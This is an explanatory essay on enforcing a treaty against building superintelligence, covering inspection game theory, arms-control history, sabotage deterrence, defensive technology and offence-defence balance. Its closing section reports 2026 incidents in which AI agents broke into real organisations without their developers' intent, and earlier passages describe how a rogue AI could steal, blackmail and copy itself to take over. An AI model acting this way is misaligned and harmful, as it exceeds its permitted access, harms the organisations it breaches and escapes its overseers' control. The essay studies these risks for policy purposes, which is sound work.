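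A training run needs chips and electricity, whereas an idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The people who drafted the treaty admit that they do not like restricting research, and that verifying the restriction would be a "complex and sensitive undertaking". Their draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, keep track of where those researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. It would also test models trained legally under supervision, because if models trained with the same FLOP kept getting better, somebody would probably be improving the methods.

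The number of people to watch depends on how much AI expertise the coalition decides is worth monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Major AI conferences have about 70,000 attendees, and millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. The coalition could plausibly keep in touch with the 5,000 company researchers, but not with everyone who has basic technical knowledge.

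Whistleblowers are also more likely to expose large projects. If each member of a secret team has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 100 has a 99% chance of being exposed that year, but a team of ten has only a 40% chance. Another problem, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges, is that publishing ways to detect forbidden research may help people evade them.

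The limits on chips may make the research ban easier to enforce. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest advances have historically needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. If that remains true, a secret team without many chips would struggle to discover an advance as important as the transformer. It would find small improvements more easily, and it could use anything published before the ban.

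Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress might come from better training data rather than new algorithms. The draft's definition of AI methods includes selecting and generating data, so the ban could cover this work. But enforcement would be harder, because cleaning up text for a banned model would look much like cleaning it up for a permitted one.

### Small models that are already available

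Limits on training do little about models that people already have. Running a model takes far less computing than training one and is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards ASI. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if governments let AI improve before signing an agreement.

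In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) shows how quickly AI abilities spread to cheap hardware. Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the model size needed to average 35% across six standard tests fell about tenfold in a year. Tuning to the tests may have inflated these scores.

Puri then estimated how much computing a criminal would need for disinformation, personalised scam emails, cloned voices and faked images. He based the size of each campaign on a real case and measured the computing needed for each piece of text, audio or imagery. Ten V100s, which are older Nvidia chips, would be more than enough for any of these campaigns and cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. He notes that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out every campaign, but he expects they soon will be able to, if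 they can't already.

He also explains why governments cannot lower the thresholds enough to cover these uses without restricting legitimate work too. He measured several legitimate uses, including predicting protein structures and recognising objects for self-driving cars, and each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns.

These crimes would not end the world, and a treaty against ASI could succeed without preventing them. But the gap would matter more if small models became able to help someone make a biological weapon. Counting chips could not prevent that, because the model would run on a computer the attacker was allowed to own.

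## What happens when a state cheats or refuses to join?

After a forbidden project is found, the other treaty members still have to act to stop it, and a state considering cheating will try to predict whether they will.

### How much inspection is enough

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. The calculation is the same as for an offender who gains nothing from a failed attempt, so the state loses on average by cheating if the chance of detection exceeds 20%. For any gain G and loss L, that threshold is G/(G + L).

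| Prize for undetected cheating | Detection needed if getting caught costs 40 | Detection needed if getting caught costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 50% | 9% |
| 400 | 91% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 40,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

A government that expects ASI to give it decisive superiority over every rival belongs near the bottom of the table. The other members can threaten it with a bigger loss, but it cannot lose more than it has. If they catch it only after it has gained that superiority, they may be unable to punish it.

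The table assumes that members always punish a state they catch. If they punish only half of the states they catch, and the rest keep their prize, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating in the first example rises from 20% to 40%. If they punish fewer than one in five, even perfect inspection does not deter cheating.

Game theorists call this an inspection game, and in the full version the inspectors also have a choice. Suppose the coalition loses 1 each time it inspects, which always exposes a cheat in time, and loses 20 when cheating goes uncaught. If the coalition always inspects, the state complies and inspecting looks like a waste, but if the coalition then stops, the state cheats. In equilibrium, the coalition inspects one time in five and the state cheats one time in twenty. Raising the penalty from 40 to 90 lets the coalition halve its inspections but does not reduce cheating.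 With the penalty at 40, the coalition does better by committing in advance to inspect slightly more than one time in five, because the state then has no reason to cheat. This is an argument for fixing inspection rates in a treaty.

### What inspectors learn besides the answer

Inspectors cost far less than armies, yet few treaties limit any of the world's military spending, which was about 2.2% of world output in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is the information inspectors gain while looking for violations. Inspectors who check that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

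In their model, a deal works only if monitoring is good enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. Suppose the inspecting state needs a 70% chance of catching a violation, and each military base the inspected state opens adds ten percentage points to that chance. If the inspected state can safely open eight bases, any detection rate from 70% to 80% is acceptable to both sides. If it can safely open only five, the chance of detection is at most 50%, which is too low for a deal.

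In the model, if inspections revealed only violations, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that breaks the deal faces the same response it would have faced without a deal, so the deal leaves neither side weaker and saves both the cost of arming. The obstacles to a deal are therefore the inspecting side's temptation to misuse what it learns, as well as the inspected side's temptation to cheat.

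Iraq shows that a state may obstruct inspectors even when it has no weapons to hide. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would have helped his enemies to kill him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the two countries fought a very destructive war over weapons that did not exist.

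Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count during construction. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Britain also resisted inspection of its stocks of war material, fearing that France would see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT I, was reached in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos.

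The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty included intrusive inspections but protected the most important installations. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

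Coe and Vaynman infer how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it, and officials can use security as an excuse. The Soviet leadership, for example, eventually concluded that its generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused all of it.

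Like the warships, a large data centre is visible to outsiders, who can detect its heat and power use. But as with the aircraft factories, they cannot easily tell what it is being used for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma that such technology creates for states, which want to limit its military uses without losing the civilian ones. A cluster that serves ordinary customers may also hold a company's most valuable models or run military software, and Scher and colleagues admit that verifying their treaty could leak sensitive information. Recording only a fingerprint of a cluster's traffic is meant to limit such leaks, as the sensor did at the missile factory.

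### Who paid to punish the cheats?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people to turn diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

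In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. They confronted Moscow privately, but nobody punished the Soviet Union, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

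Attempts to add inspections then ran into Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. American, British and Russian officials agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon stopped amid disputes over access and secrecy. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for all members, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. Its members had destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023. Most of this had belonged to Russia and the United States, which had agreed to give it up, so the inspectors mainly confirmed what those two countries wanted to show them.

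Syria was a harder test. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country by June 2014. But Syria had not declared everything, and its air force used sarin again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase that launched the attack. Seven months later, Russia vetoed the renewal of the international investigation that had blamed Syria. After another attack in 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical sites. These three countries paid for the strikes and risked hitting Russian troops, while the convention's members as a whole did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

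North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples showed that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty.

In 1994, the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor site at Yongbyon. South Korea would have suffered much of the harm, because its capital lies within range of North Korean artillery. Washington instead negotiated a freeze in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, which South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

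The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which hurt ordinary North Koreans and reduced Chinese firms' trade. China and Russia enforced them unevenly, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations. North Korea now has dozens of warheads. Its leaders apparently see them as a guarantee against invasion, and value that guarantee so highly that even certain detection did not deter them.

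A state can also stop cooperating with a treaty's inspectors. In February 2023, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. By then, the INF Treaty and two other agreements that had stabilised relations between East and West were already gone, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

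### Threatening to sabotage the project

If punishment is so uncertain, a state might prefer to destroy the forbidden project itself. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole control of ASI could dominate all others, and its rivals could not trust it to hold back. Those rivals can already sabotage such a project, because it needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and most AI companies have weak security. Each power should therefore expect the others to sabotage any attempt to build ASI, so it has little reason to try.

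The sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert interference, such as spoiling a training run, to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at each step. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on these steps in advance, discuss where the limits lie, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as preparation for a rush to build ASI.

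The scheme relies mostly on deterrence by denial, so it has to work nearly every time. If ASI is worth 1,000 to a state and an attempt costs 10, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time to deter it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where players represented the American and Chinese governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other and kept building AI, though more slowly. Abecassis acknowledges that these exercises are a small sample.

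Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues add that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so the threat is weak unless the attacker is willing to go on to broader targets. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They do not believe that any state would continue regardless if it expected such a response. This is a judgement about how governments behave under extreme pressure, and there is little evidence either way.

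The sabotage would also have to come in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* question whether states can observe a rival's progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat AI systems that carry out AI research without human help as the main danger sign. They expect the step from such systems to ASI to take months or years, long enough for a rival to intervene. Abecassis thinks this step could happen too fast for that, and that developers could automate their research so gradually that no single step would justify an attack.

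AI researchers also disagree about whether such red lines would work, according to the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One participant said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

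The comparison is less reassuring for sabotage. A nuclear power that keeps its threat vague need not do anything while the peace holds, but a state that relies on sabotage has to decide whether each new project is dangerous enough to attack. If each of two powers has a 2% chance per year of wrongly attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years is about 33%.

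*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises another danger. If developers made their projects resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only missiles could stop them, and every dispute over a data centre would carry a risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja would limit such protection to avoid this. But security weak enough to admit a rival's saboteurs would also help criminals who want to steal the model.

They reply to most of these objections that the danger comes from the race itself, since states would attack one another's projects even without a written doctrine. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford opposes relying on sabotage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are only months apart. If so, both countries have less reason to attack, and also less reason to fear a rival that ignores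 the threat of sabotage.

Abecassis accepts that states will act, but he wants them to do so much earlier, when a rival gathers a large number of chips or builds an advanced chip factory. Both are easier to see than a model's abilities. He also considers the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage circular, because without inspections a state may not know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spying to supply the first evidence and agreed inspections to follow. Earlier limits would make the spying easier, but would mean giving up some harmless uses of AI.

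### States that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are for catching up to today's best models, and nobody knows how much further away ASI is.

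They expect most states to follow if the two leaders agree, partly out of concern about the risks and partly for security and access to computing. Reluctant states would face economic sanctions. Unlike North Korea, which made its own plutonium, a holdout today would need foreign chips, and the coalition could refuse to supply them. The coalition would have less leverage if the holdout had already stockpiled chips or could make its own. Trade restrictions drew nearly every country into the Montreal Protocol, but those countries had less reason to hold out because none expected CFCs to bring it world power.

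Force would be the last resort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". An air strike on a small country's data centre would resemble the attacks on Syria, with a few strong states bearing a modest burden. A strike on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, which is why Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to be founding members. If either cheated, the other would be the only member strong enough to punish it.

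### Promises and talks in 2026

Companies have also made promises about AI that no state enforces. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was hardest to keep when the race was closest, because a company that pauses alone gives up customers and influence while its rivals continue, and the world gains little safety.

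In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down together. He proposed admitting outside evaluators to AI companies, coordinating the companies' pace of development, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Admitting evaluators does not put a company far behind its rivals, so it can do this without waiting for them.

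At the end of the same month, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October, Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

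The White House and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment but no fine. If the embarrassment is a loss of 1 and skipping the controls is a gain of 10, the auditors, whom the company chooses, would have to catch it more than 91% of the time to deter it.

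The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims would limit what either country builds.

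Bessent said that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, since a person who approves every machine recommendation looks much the same as one who weighs each of them. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a ban on building it.

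Talks of this kind have led to limits before. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed SALT I nine years later. If the computing needed to train a given AI model keeps falling to a third of the previous year's level, it would fall nearly 20,000-fold in nine years.

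## Can better defences take the place of policing?

Policing works badly against small groups with cheap equipment, such as attackers running a small AI model on their own computer. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by building defences so good that most attacks fail. If an engineered virus could not spread and hackers could not break into a power station, a coalition would have less reason to look for the people who might try.

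Such defences are a form of deterrence by denial. They work against an attacker who has nothing to lose, and the defender does not need to know in advance who the attacker is.

### Armour for the sheep

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of this idea defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and to favour those that do not give a central authority more power. He divides the work into four areas. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) covers physical defence, including fortifications and services that survive disasters, such as Starlink's satellite internet, and biological defence, including vaccines and cleaner air. The other two areas are cyber defence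 and "info defence", meaning tools that help people resist manipulation.

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) describes an imagined pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean most indoor air, and pocket devices that monitor viruses rather than people can detect the new virus within a day of scientists sequencing it. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months without compulsory lockdowns.

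He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. Catching every attacker would require universal surveillance under a dominant power, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

Buterin first presented defence as an alternative to slowing AI down. The criticism he found most persuasive was that dangerous AI might arrive within a few years, long before anyone could finish the defences. In January 2025 he therefore discussed two ways to gain time. Courts could make people pay for harm done with AI, including the owners of any equipment the AI hacked. This would give those owners a reason to secure it. If that was not enough, governments could arrange to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. He calls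 both measures temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) tests the idea against a well-known scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. He replies that if AI has made technology that advanced, people will have better defences too. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid testing by three and stronger immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says a reduction of that size would stop even measles.

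An 18-fold cut in transmission would stop measles only if the defences reached nearly everyone. Someone with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population with no immunity, so an 18-fold cut brings the number down to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. A tenfold cut leaves 1.5, and the disease keeps spreading. If the measures cut transmission 18-fold for only 90% of contacts and do nothing for the rest, each case still infects about 2.3 people. Under the same assumptions, stopping measles would take about 99% coverage, while a disease that spreads to three people per case would need about 71%. So even with these strong measures, the most contagious diseases could still spread if a few places went without them.

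Buterin argues that a good chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position and could lose it, though he does not claim that people would win such a war easily. This reasoning applies less well to a fanatic with no position to lose. Buterin's argument also depends on the AI not controlling the world's local security forces, not being able to hack everyone's defences at once, and not dominating public debate so thoroughly that nobody bothers to build defences. All three conditions become hard to meet if one developer gets far ahead of everyone else, which is why he wants AI abilities to spread.

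### Adapting to AI that has already spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that AI abilities spread whether or not anyone wants them to. As training gets cheaper, rules about who may build a given AI have to cover ever smaller developers, and eventually private citizens. Such rules block good uses along with bad ones. An AI that knows nothing about viruses, for example, can help neither a terrorist nor a medical student.

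"Adaptation" here means anything that reduces the harm from AI abilities without changing which abilities exist or who has them. Society can make a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, make the attempt less likely to succeed, or limit the damage afterwards. To protect a power grid from hackers who use AI, for instance, governments could agree to prosecute attackers across borders, operators could use AI to find intruders, and spare equipment with a rapid repair plan could limit the damage.

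In this scheme, preventing an attempt still involves police and courts. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and their examples illustrate the method without showing that any measure works. Repair also requires survivors, so it is a better response to attacks on power grids than to gambles with everyone's survival.

### When more spending favours the defender

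The offence-defence balance describes how much each side must spend to overcome the other. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat $1 million of defences, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio, which most writers treat as fixed, can change as both sides spend more, even if their spending grows in proportion.

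Their first model describes an invasion across a front with ten points. Each side can usefully place at most one unit of troops at any point, and the attacker breaks through where it has more than twice the defender's strength. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

The other model describes hackers looking for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. A system has ten flaws, and each unit of effort finds one at random. Defenders repair the flaws they find, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the attacker uses A units of effort and the defender uses D, the attacker ends up with A × (10 − D)/10 usable flaws on average, as long as neither uses more than ten units.

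| Effort by each side | Troops that break through | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, when both sides spend more, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels of spending, the defender has many gaps, and extra effort helps the attacker find them. As spending grows, the defender eventually fills all the gaps.

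AI could push software towards the bottom of the table by making it much easier for everyone to find flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this to favour defenders in the long run if defenders find most of the flaws in their software faster than programmers add new ones. The short-run effect is unclear because attackers may gain first. Defenders would also do better if both sides used similar tools, since both would then tend to find the same flaws.

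But a large system can remain unsafe even when nearly all its flaws have been found. If it has 1,000 flaws and both sides find 99% of them, the attacker will still have, on average, about ten that the defender missed. The model also assumes that defenders spend as much as attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organisations with outdated security, points out that an attacker who spends anything has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing.

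Garfinkel and Dafoe think that more spending on both sides may eventually favour defence against swarms of drones, but they doubt that it would favour missile defence.

Improving defences may also make things worse for a while. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defending is much easier than attacking. When attacking is much easier, wars are likely but short, with small losses. States do worst in between, because they need large arsenals to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. A coalition that only partly closes the gap between attack and defence could end up in this middle range, though the model covers rival states and not terrorists or rogue AI systems.

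### Advantages on each side

Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AI systems that obey their owners could stop one that is trying to take over. An attacking system can steal money, blackmail people and copy itself to hacked computers. A defending system has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A private security company's system can protect clients' computers but can do little elsewhere. A police force can act only after somebody breaks a law, and only within its own country. An army or a secret service can go further but risks starting a war.

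Barten and Martin's hardest case is an AI that gains power through legal means such as persuasion and trade, since a law-abiding defender could not act against it. They warn that if governments gave defending systems wider powers, those powers could themselves threaten citizens.

Defenders also have to protect every area an attacker might target. Suppose an attacker could win by computer hacking, disease, physical force or persuasion, and the defences in each area have a 95% chance of holding. If failures are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 81%. Adding more layers within one area helps a lot, because an attacker must get through all of them. But better protection against disease does not stop an attacker from hacking a hospital's computers.

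Repairing software also takes time. An attacker can use a new flaw immediately, but a defender such as a hospital has to test each repair and install it without interrupting its services. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists hospitals among the organisations that repair software slowly. It adds that attackers can run an unreliable AI tool repeatedly until it works, whereas defenders need a reliable one.

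The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that an attack on a computer system usually takes several steps, each of which gives the defender another chance to notice. If an attack takes ten steps and the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each, it has an 89% chance of noticing the attack. Noticing helps only if someone responds before the last step.

*Cybersecurity AI* reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live computer systems. When defenders had to keep their services running as well as secure them, attackers and defenders did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers. But both sides in the contests worked under the same constraints, unlike a hospital and a criminal gang.

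Defenders can also draw on far more money, staff and official cooperation. A cautious majority with 99% of the world's resources could outspend the reckless minority 99 to one, although it would have to protect nearly everything the minority might attack. It would usually have better AI too, since the developers with the most resources tend to develop new abilities first. How much this lead helps depends on the field.

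### Computers and germs

One advantage for software defenders is that they can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. AI is already good at finding flaws to repair. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted and some they had not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Buterin expects software makers eventually to find all the serious flaws before release, though he admits that most experts are less optimistic.

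Attackers use the same AI abilities as defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a developer's November 2025 account of an intruder who automated 80% to 90% of the work of a break-in. It also says defenders find AI tools hard to adopt in critical services because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality.

Software defenders can send out a repair over the internet, but defenders in biology have to make a vaccine or drug and get it to people, and each new pathogen may need a different one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker AI. The paper adds that defenders lose their lead altogether if a field reaches a ceiling beyond which better AI makes no difference.

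However, a biological attacker needs laboratory equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, while a hacker needs only a computer. AI is reducing the need for skill. One study found that a 2025 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virus experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains very uncertain how much such results raise the real risk. Where materials are still hard to get, a coalition can also screen purchases, such as DNA orders, though this is a form of policing.

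Broad defences such as air filters avoid part of the problem because they work on pathogens nobody has seen before. But they cost money every year and protect only the buildings that have them.

These differences make it misleading to ask which side AI favours overall. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance rather than "the" balance, because each one depends on who is fighting, how, and over what. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that the question is useful even within computer security. "Offence-defence balance" can refer to the ease of an attack, the damage it does or the power it gives to threaten people, and these can move in different directions. The aim would also be to help defenders whatever the answer. But the answer matters to a coalition, because it has to decide which fields still need policing. The evidence gives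 it more reason to rely on defence in software than in biology.

### If everyone has an obedient AI

Buterin wants AI to spread so that nobody gets too far ahead. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, thinks this ends in disaster even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. His *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and sets out the argument in steps:

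1. Developers will probably build AGI that follows their orders, because they like power and because this seems easier than giving it good values.
2. The first owners might try to prevent anyone else from building AGI. If AI improves gradually, doing so would be difficult and perhaps violent, so they may hold back.
3. AGI then spreads to more owners, and the systems become able to improve themselves.
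4. Any owner can order a system to hide, build factories, make itself more intelligent and attack when it is ready. Whoever does so first probably wins.

Herd expects the worst owner to attack first, since decent people are reluctant to risk mass destruction. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack. With ten owners, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does so within ten years, and with 100 owners it is almost certain. If defences stopped 99% of attacks, the chance of a successful one within ten years with 100 owners would fall to about 10%. As with the catch rate for policing, the defences have to improve as the number of possible attackers grows.

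One reader objected that the argument contradicts itself, because if the first attack wins, the first owners of AGI could also prevent anyone else from building it, so prevention cannot be so difficult. Herd answered that such an act can succeed and still be bloody, which gives decent owners a reason to put it off until somebody worse does it. The objection still weakens the second step of Herd's argument. He later thought that the first owners probably would try to prevent others from building AGI, even at some risk.

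Herd considers several possible solutions. Nuclear powers have avoided war with each other so far, but there are only nine of them. A few AGI owners with similar values could act together to stop AGI from spreading further. A coalition could also watch everyone, perhaps using encryption to protect privacy. After the discussion, he thought that people could survive a handful of superintelligent systems under government control, though not indefinitely. His main hope is that leaders will see the danger and agree to halt the spread.

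The disagreement with Buterin depends on whether an attacker can prepare in secret and whether being slightly more intelligent is enough to win. Herd cites Eli Tyre, who similarly argues that if powerful AI leads to attacks that are cheap or quiet to prepare, and that favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, somebody must prevent its spread. Buterin doubts that such attacks would favour the more intelligent side. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

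In a comment on Barten and Martin's article, Herd says he thinks similar defences would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent new kinds of attack, so they would provide months or years of protection. If so, policing would still be needed, although the extra time could be valuable. Defenders would also have to search for an attacker that hid underground or left Earth.

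### The break-ins of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said in February that there were no reports of an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world. By summer, AI agents had broken into several real organisations. The developers had not intended any of these attacks, so the incidents are a rough test of how quickly people notice and stop AI systems that break the rules.

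| What happened | When | Made public | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breached three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents probed American government websites | Summer | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

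Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, knew that its own agents were responsible. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not conclude that they had probably done it, or move to contain them, until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

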